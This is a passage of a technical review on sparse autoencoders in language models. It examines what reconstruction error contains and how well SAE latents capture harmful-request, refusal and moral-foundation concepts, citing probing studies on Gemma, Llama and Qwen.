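Finding a moral distinction with a probe on the error is weak evidence that the SAE lost that distinction, unless a probe on the reconstruction fails to find it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If a reconstruction were exactly the activation scaled to 90% of its length, the error would be the same activation scaled to 10%. A probe could then find every distinction from the activation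 in the error, even though the SAE had lost none of them.

The test also needs many labelled texts. An activation in Gemma 2 2B consists of 2,304 numbers. With fewer training texts than that, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so only its score on new texts is informative.

This test doesn't detect absorption. In the harm and torture example, full absorption leaves no error, so a probe on the reconstruction detects harm even in the torture cases that the harm latent misses. To find absorption, a researcher has to compare the probe on the reconstruction with the general latent.

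Several studies have run parts of the test. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the angular error in estimates of a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single latent passed the study's validation criteria for this quantity. The model therefore represents the angular error, but we can't tell from that comparison whether the information is spread across several latents or is only in the SAE's reconstruction error.

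In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained probes on 113 labelled tasks using the small model Pythia-160m. The probes used the original activation, the full reconstruction, all the latents, or only one, two or five of them. Comparing these probes can show whether the SAE has lost a distinction or spread it over many latents. Researchers have also probed reconstructions for harmful intent, which belongs with the tests on harmful requests. But neither Deshpande nor Engels and colleagues trained a probe to detect a named concept in the error, so there is little direct evidence about which concepts the error contains.

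### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the error as a whole. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these to predict the SAE's error from the activation, then tested the regressions on the rest.

One regression predicted the squared length of the error, which measures how badly the SAE does on a given token. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variation, depending on the SAE. Another had the harder task of predicting the whole error vector, which also includes the direction of what the SAE left out, and it explained between 15% and 72%. The paper's abstract gives these results as about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, but a particular SAE may be far from either figure. If the reconstructions were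 merely too short, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so shortening does not account for the result.

The second regression divides the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Here $B$ is the fitted weight matrix, with the constant term omitted. A feature with no latent should contribute mainly to the linear error. Suppose torture has its own direction, at right angles to every other feature, and no latent. Whenever torture is present, the error contains that direction in proportion to the feature's strength, and a linear map can predict this part of the error from the activation.

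Mistakes in using existing latents are less predictable. Suppose a harm latent fires only when harm's strength is at least 0.5. At 0.4 the error contains all of the harm, and at 0.6 it contains none. No linear function of harm's strength can fit this pattern. Weak cases that the harm latent misses would therefore contribute to the nonlinear error, even though the dictionary has a latent for harm.

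Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources: features that the SAE has not learned, mistakes that the SAE introduces, and a dense component that a few latents cannot represent. To test whether their method can separate the last two, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, because they knew exactly which latents made them up. They then removed latents from the dictionary and added random noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstructions.

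The method worked less well on sums of random directions. With 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, the linear map did not fully recover the missing features, even when Engels and colleagues added no noise. Suppose a rare moral feature is present with strength 1 on one token in 10,000, and other features overlap with its direction, adding interference with a variance of 0.001 that the map cannot cancel. The best linear prediction recovers only 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%, of the feature. The other 91% counts as nonlinear error. A probe could still find the feature easily in that error, because the interference is typically only about 0.03 in size, compared with the feature's strength of 1. The "nonlinear" label therefore doesn't rule out a missing feature with a simple direction of its own.

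### How the two parts differ

Two experiments suggest that the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error. One repeated the length test on each part of the error. If a vector is a sum of features at right angles, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, its squared length is a weighted count of the features present, which a linear regression can predict. Across 329 SAEs, the linear error's length was clearly easier to predict than the nonlinear error's.

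In the other experiment, Engels and colleagues trained separate new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, choosing a case where the two parts were about the same size. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error, so the nonlinear error is far from pure noise. Automated tests rated the latents from the linear error as about five percentage points more interpretable, which, like the gap in explained variance, is a small difference.

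Replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes the language model worse at predicting text. Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error and measured how much performance recovered. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. The model therefore depends on both, at least for predicting ordinary text.

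*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) gives more concrete evidence of what the error can contain. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues took an SAE trained on educational web pages and trained a second SAE to predict its error on specialized texts. The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, and an average of five were active on each token during training. The table shows the results for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B.

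| Texts | Variance explained by the original SAE | With the second SAE | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |

Many of the new latents were interpretable. Those from the UN debates responded to diplomatic terms, policy frameworks and peacekeeping operations. On chemistry texts, the new latents averaged 0.75 in an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.67 for latents from the original SAE on general text. One new latent responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar latents in the original dictionary concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk.

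Koriagin and colleagues compared individual latents and did not probe the reconstruction, so the original SAE may still have represented oxygen through a combination of latents. But the results show that a large part of the error can consist of learnable, fairly specific features. The error also depends on the text. The same SAE left 28% of the variance unexplained on general web text and 54% on Russian text, so the average error over web pages is a poor guide to the error on texts about elder abuse or racial discrimination.

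### Whether a larger dictionary would remove the error

Wider dictionaries have smaller errors, mostly because the linear part of the error shrinks. At a middle layer of each Gemma 2 model, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, provided L0 was fixed. At other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error.

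If the trend at the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries would find more of the missing features but never remove the nonlinear error. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain too. Engels and colleagues interpret this remaining linear error as the dense component.

Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well as the difference in size increased. If a small SAE reconstructs the report about the carer unusually badly, a larger one probably will too.

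A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. This method chooses the active latents afresh for each activation, so it should have removed more of the nonlinear error if the harm latent's threshold were the main source.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, often reflect real directions in the model. When the researchers removed these directions and trained new SAEs, fewer dense latents appeared. Some dense latents tracked a token's position or part of speech, and others affected how certain the model was about the next word. If the dense component of the error is similar, much of it may have nothing to do with moral content. But the paper studied what SAEs had learned,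 so its results are only indirect evidence about what SAEs leave out.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, extended the study of dictionary size to all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs. They describe the error $L$ of an SAE with $n$ latents, at a fixed L0, as

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and $B$ is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Even if $B$ is zero, the error can fall slowly. Zaher and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.181 for one layer of GPT-4 with 50 active latents. At that rate, doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 46 times as many latents.

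The exponent varied between layers, and the shape of the activations predicted it better than depth did. Zaher and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy locally and how strongly their surface curves. These properties are correlated in real models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, varying each property independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAEs grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error was left at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. A small set of straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, so some error remains when L0 is limited. If a language model arranges kinds and degrees of harm on a curved surface, the error may contain fine differences between cases even when the dictionary has many harm latents.

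The evidence for a permanent floor in real models is weaker. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the floor, $B$, at only six layers, three in each model. In both models, layers with more dimensions and greater curvature had a higher floor, but with only three layers per model, this pattern would appear in both by chance one time in 36. The public SAEs of different sizes had also received different amounts of training. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

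A larger dictionary may also use its new latents for common features with several dimensions before it reaches rare ones. In Michaud and colleagues' toy models, some shapes could take up thousands of latents before the loss stopped improving. Training on a narrower domain is an alternative to widening the dictionary. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that SAEs trained only on medical text left a smaller error on such text, and that less of this error was linearly predictable.

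### Why the size of the error is a poor guide

Unexplained variance is an average over all tokens, so rare features hardly affect it. Suppose an average token has 20 features, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the others. The average squared length of an activation is then 20. A feature for financial exploitation that appears on one token in 10,000 adds 0.0001 to this average, or 0.0005% of the total. An SAE that left only 0.1% unexplained could omit 200 such features. Yet on a token where the feature appears, it makes up about 5% of the squared length, which may be enough for the model to use and a probe to detect. Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule suggests that rare concepts are also the least likely to have their own latents.

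Squared error also doesn't depend on what a feature means. If a moral feature and a punctuation feature have the same strength and frequency, omitting either adds the same amount to the error. Deshpande proves a related result for linear probes refitted after reconstruction. Two SAEs can have exactly the same squared error and L0, yet each can preserve the predictions of a probe that the other distorts. The proof uses only two texts, each with its own direction. One SAE exaggerates the first text's direction, and the other exaggerates the second's.

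Deshpande also found such differences in practice. GPT-2 SAEs that were trained partly to preserve the predictions of linear probes distorted those predictions 10.6% to 11.4% less than ordinary SAEs did, with almost the same reconstruction error. Of the random prediction targets tested, 67% to 69% did clearly better with the new SAEs, but 9% to 10% did clearly worse. These targets had no meaning, so the experiment cannot show whether a target such as financial exploitation would do better or worse.

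A low error doesn't guarantee good coverage by individual latents either. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE for the vision model DINOv3. The SAE's normalized squared error was at most 0.211, but only 26.4% of the labelled classes in its test images had a latent that matched them well. Some of the remaining classes may be spread over several latents.

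A large error can also be harmless. If an SAE returned every activation at half its length, the error would have 25% of the activation's squared length, but a probe could still find every distinction in the reconstruction. The error may also have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks: copying, matching verbs to their subjects, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. It tested how well the effects of latents, when combined, predicted the model's behaviour. The predictions were no more likely to have the wrong sign on prompts with more unexplained variance, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. But these tasks depend on grammar and names. A judgement about whether the carer has exploited the pensioner could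 depend on a part of the activation that these tasks don't use.

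## Tests on harmful requests and refusal

A chat model that refuses dangerous requests must somehow distinguish them from harmless ones. Researchers can look for this distinction in the model's activations and check whether an SAE represents it. There are already collections of requests that a model should refuse, so labels are easier to obtain than they would be for injustice. These tests come closer to moral concepts than spelling tests do, but a harmful request differs from a text about harm. For example, a request to summarize a murder trial is about harm but isn't harmful.

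### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They trained their probes on 4,046 requests and used 1,014 more for validation. Another 3,850 requests came from different sources and included reworded requests held out of training.

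They expected SAEs to do well on these new requests. A linear probe on the whole activation has thousands of weights, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training requests. A probe that can use only a few latents should be less likely to pick up these differences.

The results showed the opposite. The main score was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation requests and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent could fit even the training requests. A probe using five latents closed most of the gap, and one using about 20 fitted the training set but still did worse than the linear probe on new requests.

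Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by the amounts shown in the table.

| SAE | Training requests | Test requests of the same kind | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these differences are in AUROC, like the main scores, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.95 on new requests. It would rank a harmful request below a harmless one in about 1 in 20 pairs, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the probe on the activations.

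The SAE may have left out information needed to separate the new requests. Alternatively, several directions in the reconstruction might separate the training requests equally well, and the probe may have learned one that doesn't work on the new requests. A probe trained on reconstructions of the new requests could tell these cases apart. The three-way test that locates a lost distinction would also need a probe on the reconstruction error.

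The comparison also slightly favored the linear probe, which benefited from a data correction that SAE latents had made possible. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the final probes.

### How a probe can miss a new kind of request

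Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons for the SAE's poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly, or it may lack some of them. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents doesn't favour the real signal. The question mark latent is an example of this last problem.

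Feature splitting could produce the second problem. For example, the training requests might concern violence and drugs, while the new ones include a request for help emptying a pensioner's account. If the SAE has a separate latent for each subject, a probe limited to a few latents will use those for violence and drugs and leave out the fraud latent, because it never fired in training. If the model also has a general harm direction, a linear probe on the activation can learn it from the training requests and apply it to fraud.

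Absorption would affect the few-latent probe in much the same way, but a probe on the whole reconstruction should still work. The reconstruction probes scored lower, which suggests that absorption was not the only problem.

### One chat latent against 32 web-text latents

A model's refusal direction is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found that this direction is closely connected with whether a chat model refuses. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used it to test how well SAEs represent a known, meaningful direction.

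They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One SAE used activations from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used activations from conversations with chatbots. They trained each on 400 million tokens and kept all other settings the same.

For each SAE, they reconstructed the activations at the end of 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. They then compared the refusal direction in the original activations, $r$, with the one in the reconstructions, $\hat r$:

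$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar f_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) v_i$$

The bars indicate averages. The decoder's constant cancels out, so $\hat r$ is a sum of decoder directions, each weighted by how much more active its latent is on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

The chat SAE's $\hat r$ was clearly closer to the true refusal direction $r$. The researchers then took the latents with the largest weights in each SAE, refitted the weights, and measured how well different numbers of latents could reconstruct $r$. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than one latent from the chat SAE.

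The most heavily weighted latent in the chat SAE fires at the end of harmful requests. The second also does, often when the request is sexual, and the third fires at the end of harmless requests and has a negative weight. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fires at the end of the chatbot's replies, and the second fires on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. Only the third, which fires at the end of harmless requests, is obviously related to the task.

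Even the chat SAE may have split the concept of a harmful request across latents. If its general latent for harmful requests doesn't activate on sexual ones, that would be absorption, but averages over 64 requests can't show whether this happens.

### Missing or shattered

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the web-text SAE's result could arise because the dictionary lacks the relevant concepts or because it spreads them across many latents. If the direction is only spread out, $\hat r$ should be close to $r$ but need many latents. If part of the direction is missing, $\hat r$ should differ from $r$ however many latents contribute.

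The web-text SAE had both problems. Its $\hat r$ matched the refusal direction less well, and it needed many latents to represent the part it did capture. Smith and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 9B also fit a mixture of the two problems. About 20 latents together could do what no single latent could, which suggests shattering, and the reconstruction probe's loss on new requests suggests that something was also missing.

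The web-text SAE has a latent that fires on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", which Kissane and colleagues interpret as referring to harm. But the SAE seems to lack a latent for the narrower concept of a harmful request that has just ended. This concept matters much more for a chatbot than for someone reading web pages.

They suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text to earn a latent in a dictionary of this size. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applied here and every latent were alive, a concept would need to appear about 30 times per million tokens for even odds of getting one. Nobody counted how often harmful requests appear in the two collections, but further comparisons show that the training text matters:

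- An SAE that saw only the users' instructions from the chats still did better on many of the tests than the web-text SAE, with a quarter as many tokens.
- An SAE trained on chats using the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE for the chat model.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text. Three SAEs trained on chat data all did better than the same web-text SAE, but that SAE could have come from an unlucky training run. However, the project began when one of the researchers found that a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, also trained on general text, spread the refusal direction over many latents, which makes chance less likely to be the whole explanation.

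Rarity in the training data may not be the whole explanation either. Smith and colleagues continued training their SAE on chats, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the requests from the probe's own training set made no clear difference. These extra examples should have helped if rarity were the only problem, although the further training may have been too short for new latents to develop fully.

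### The same latents before and after chat training

The refusal direction is also hard to reconstruct from a wider dictionary trained on general text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the base model of Gemma 2 2B, then applied it to the chat model. They chose the latents whose average activity rose most on harmful requests and measured how closely a weighted sum of those latents' decoder directions could match the chat model's refusal direction. They repeated the procedure with latents chosen from the base model's activations.

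| Latents used | Cosine similarity, chosen on chat model | Cosine similarity, chosen on base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The match is still much better than chance, since 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically reach a similarity of no more than about 0.17.

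Some of the missing 74% may still be in the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues used only latents that are more active on harmful requests, and gave none of them a negative weight. Kissane and colleagues also used latents for harmless requests, which can contribute to the difference with a negative weight. Summing over every latent would show how much the dictionary lacks.

Only 5 of the 64 latents chosen on the chat model were also among the 64 chosen on the base model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that chat training changes when existing latents fire instead of requiring an entirely new set. If so, a name based on the texts on which a latent fires in the base model could be misleading for the chat model. For example, a latent that seems unrelated to harm in web text might fire on harmful requests after chat training.

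Part of the difference may come from where the researchers took the activations. In the chat model they used the last token of the template that surrounds a request, and in the base model they used a line break after the request. Some latents may have responded to these tokens rather than to a change in the model.

### Classifiers for dangerous biology

SAEs do better in some tests on a narrower kind of harmful request. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognize requests connected with biological weapons, and compared those that used SAE latents with those that used the original activations (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They tested a small language model and Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with about a million latents for Sonnet.

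Classifiers based on latents were competitive with those based on the original activations, and the better one depended on the test. Classifiers based on latents did best on artificial requests when they could use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the request. For Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers based on the original activations did slightly better on requests written by people. When the researchers converted one set of artificial requests into other languages and formats, the classifiers based on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those based on the original activations.

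This last result is the opposite of what Smith and colleagues found with harmful intent. The subject may explain part of the difference, since biology has a recognizable vocabulary and harmful intent can involve almost any subject. The SAE's training text may also have helped. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues included much more biology text than usual, which improved the classifiers on every set except the one written by people. For the translated requests, they used an SAE whose training text was 90% biology.

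A classifier that used only the reconstruction error did about as well as one that used latents or full activations. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that the reconstructed vectors may be too short, which would leave traces of the active latents in the error. Where the latents did worse than the activations, adding the error eliminated the difference, so the error may also contain information that the latents lack. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

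### Probing on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 labelled text datasets, because any single task might happen to suit SAEs or not. Most of the datasets are unrelated to morality, but four involve judgements about commonsense morality, duty, justice or virtue, and three concern toxic, hateful or offensive language. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

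For each task, the researchers chose the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results when the method for each task was chosen on validation data. The SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score on new texts. They also found no meaningful average improvement with small training sets, unequal classes or incorrect labels.

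Two of the tasks resemble the moral concepts in this report. The scores below are AUROCs, and the last column is for a probe that learns which tokens in a text to weight most.

| Task | Linear probe on last token | Best of six SAE probes | Probe that weighs all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.860 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |

The SAE comes first on neither task, even though picking the best of six after seeing the scores favours it. On hate speech, an SAE probe that uses the whole text beats a linear probe that uses only the last token, but not a linear probe that also uses the whole text. Over a sample of 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of comparisons when only they could use the whole text, and 8.7% when both kinds of probe could. This may account for some of the advantage that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found for latents, since their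 classifiers on the original activations combined tokens more crudely.

Kantamneni and colleagues also trace one failure to a single latent that responds to the phrase "living room". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English texts but fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A harm latent could similarly score almost perfectly on requests in one language or style and miss the same requests in another.

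An abstract concept may also have different latents in different subject areas. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 2 represents whether a question can be answered. They used questions about short passages to choose latents from dictionaries of about 131,000, then tested those latents on other kinds of question, including equations and questions about celebrities.

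On the original kind of question, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the linear probe about 0.9. Both were unreliable on the other kinds. The dictionary contained good latents for several of these, but they were not the ones the researchers had chosen using passages. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original kind of question but did not beat the best single latent on the others. Heindrich and colleagues suggest feature splitting as one cause.

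The linear probe also failed in some cases in this study, so its near-perfect result on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B may be partly due to that task. A probe for injustice might transfer much less well.

### Whether harmful intent is one feature

A probe can detect a concept that the model does not represent as a single feature. Suppose a model represents ten kinds of harmful request with ten directions at right angles to each other and has no general direction for harm. Each harmful request contains one of these directions at strength 1, and harmless requests contain none. A linear probe that adds up the ten directions gives 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so its AUROC is 1.

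A perfect SAE for this model has ten latents, each firing on a tenth of the harmful requests. A probe on one latent has an AUROC of only 0.55, because it ranks 10% of the harmful requests above the harmless ones and ties the other 90% with them, and a tie counts as half. With five latents the AUROC is 0.75, and with ten it is 1. When the probe uses only a few latents, the SAE looks much worse than the linear probe, although it has found exactly the features the model uses. An SAE that had split a real harm feature into ten latents would get the same scores.

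Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a fundamental concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the probe has found a mixture. They still count the result against SAEs as a practical tool, because people want to detect harmful intent whether or not the model has a single feature for it.

Performance on new kinds of harm could help settle the question. In the model with ten directions, a linear probe trained on those ten kinds of harm would fail on an eleventh, because it would not have learned the direction for that kind. The near-perfect result on new requests to Gemma 2 9B would therefore be good evidence for a shared harm direction if those requests involved new kinds of harm. But they may have involved familiar kinds from a different source, in which case a mixture of separate directions would work just as well.

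There is some evidence that harmful intent has more than one part. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of latents for harm and refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents were involved in refusing all seven categories of harmful request they examined, while others were specific to certain categories. They associate the shared latents with refusal and the specific ones with harm. If they are right, many harmful requests may be linked inside these models more by the refusal they lead to than by a general concept of harm.

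Yeo and colleagues also found that a probe on a few refusal latents beat a linear probe on unfamiliar requests, scoring 0.86 for Gemma and 0.75 for Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the linear probe. This test and the one by Smith and colleagues counted different answers as correct, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Yeo and colleagues tested reworded harmful requests that the models had answered, and expected the probe to class them as harmless because the models had not refused. A linear probe therefore lost points for recognizing these requests as harmful. The result supports using latents to predict refusal, but not to detect harm.

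Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects more generally to using such probes to judge SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE, with a readable latent for every concept, might not give probes that generalize better than linear ones. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether the SAE found those concepts. One reply in the same exchange is that a small gap between the two kinds of probe would have been tolerable, but a large one means either that harmful intent is not a true concept for the model or that the SAEs are poor.

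Marks thinks a fairer test would select a probe's latents by their meanings. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks by having a language model rank latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but not on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar texts.

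The labels could also be wrong. In a dictionary of about a million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset. They had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority label more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels did. A harm latent that doesn't match the labels might likewise track harm more consistently than the labelers did, but there may be no majority view to check it against.

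### Tests with dictionaries of up to a million latents

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of dictionary size in this area. They compared probes built on SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. Size made almost no difference to the probes' average score, though the smaller dictionaries did very slightly better. L0 mattered more, and higher values gave better probes.

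This average combines scores from all 113 tasks and from probes that use different numbers of latents, so it could hide a large effect on moral concepts. If the scores on the seven tasks about morality and abusive language all fell by 0.1 in the largest dictionary, the average would fall by only about 0.006. Splitting could also lower the scores of probes that use one latent while new, more specific latents raise the scores of probes that use many, and the two effects might cancel out.

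The other studies don't fill this gap, because their dictionaries differ in more than size. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used a dictionary of about a million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, but their other results came from a different language model. The dictionary in *Feature Drift* is twice as wide as those of Kissane and colleagues, but it also differs in model, design and training text.

Kissane and colleagues proposed repeating their refusal test on the public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents, but nobody appears to have published the results. If the web-text SAE lacked a latent for harmful requests only because it was too small, a larger SAE should have a latent much closer to the refusal direction. If larger SAEs instead split the concept into more latents, their best single latent should be no closer, and matching the direction should take more latents.

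## Studies of moral foundations, and how to test a moral concept for absorption

Harmful requests involve only one moral distinction, and developers train chat models to act on it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for latents that match the five domains of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its SAE experiments used the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

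### Latents near five moral foundations

The researchers started from published one-sentence vignettes. In one, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more in the same style, and experts reviewed them. This gave 216 to 242 vignettes for each foundation. Another 216 vignettes concerned social norms with no moral content.

They recorded the model's activation at the last token of each vignette. The direction for care is the average activation on care vignettes minus the average on social-norm vignettes, scaled to length 1:

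$$v_{\text{care}} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{care}} - \bar{x}_{\text{norms}}}{\lVert \bar{x}_{\text{care}} - \bar{x}_{\text{norms}} \rVert_2}$$

At every fourth layer, they compared this direction with the decoder direction of every latent and kept the ten latents with the highest cosine similarity. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. GPT-5.1 described each latent from those passages and assigned it to a foundation if the evidence was strong. Five people who knew the theory checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

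The dictionaries for the two Llama models and Qwen2.5 each have about 131,000 latents, and those for Qwen3 have 32,768. Each model has SAEs of only one size, so the study cannot show what happens to care or fairness as a dictionary grows.

An appendix plots the average similarity of the ten nearest latents at each layer but does not list the values. In the chat version of Llama, similarity is highest at layer 15, and care and sanctity score higher than loyalty and authority. In the base version, similarity is highest at layer 19, and loyalty and fairness score higher than sanctity and authority. Chat training may have caused this reversal, but the two versions also had different SAEs, trained on different text.

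According to the paper, the care latents in the chat version of Llama divide into physical suffering and emotional distress. The evidence for this division is poor. The example for physical suffering, latent 44965 at layer 23, does respond to graphic accounts of suffering, including one of maggots eating a rabbit alive. But the paper's table assigns the example for emotional distress, latent 90260 at layer 19, to authority and describes it as responding to organizational management systems. The other care latents in the table respond to topics such as atrocities, school shootings, pollution and online safety, and none is specifically about emotional distress.

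The two latents also come from SAEs at different layers, so they cannot be the result of one latent splitting in a larger dictionary. To show a split, the researchers would have needed a smaller dictionary at the same layer with one latent that covered both kinds of suffering.

There may be other mistakes in the tables. Two care latents have the same layer and number in the tables for the base and chat versions of Llama, but different descriptions. Such a match would be very unlikely by chance in two separately trained sets of SAEs.

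### Why the ten nearest latents cannot reveal a gap

Ranking features by their similarity to a concept always produces a top ten, even if the dictionary contains nothing about the concept. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so if all 131,072 decoder directions were random, the ten nearest to the care direction would still have an average similarity of about 0.06.

The Llama latents score well above the paper's baseline similarity for an arbitrary direction. This is good evidence of some connection with the moral foundations, provided the baseline also averages only the ten nearest latents. But the connection can be loose, since the tables list a latent for low-calorie, nutritious food under care, one for the quality of medical studies under fairness, and one for job titles containing "assistant" under authority.

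The problem is clearest for loyalty, for which the researchers found no confident match. The method still returned ten latents at every layer they examined, and would have done so even if the dictionary had no latent for loyalty.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affect the model's answers to a moral questionnaire. In the chat version of Llama, pushing the activation along the decoder directions of the ten loyalty latents raised the loyalty score by 0.301 per unit of strength, compared with 0.081 for the loyalty direction itself. Some of these latents therefore seem related to loyalty. But this experiment bypasses the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. A latent that fired only on texts about football fans could raise the loyalty score and still fail to fire on a text about a soldier who betrays his unit.

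None of these experiments measures recall. The researchers could have counted how many care vignettes activated at least one care latent. They could have done the same with the labelled Reddit posts they used to check the foundation directions. In that check, the fairness direction in the chat version of Llama separated posts about fairness only weakly from the rest, and at some layers it pointed the wrong way. So the ten latents nearest to that direction may not be the best ones for detecting unfairness in ordinary writing.

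### Latents that follow the word "morally"

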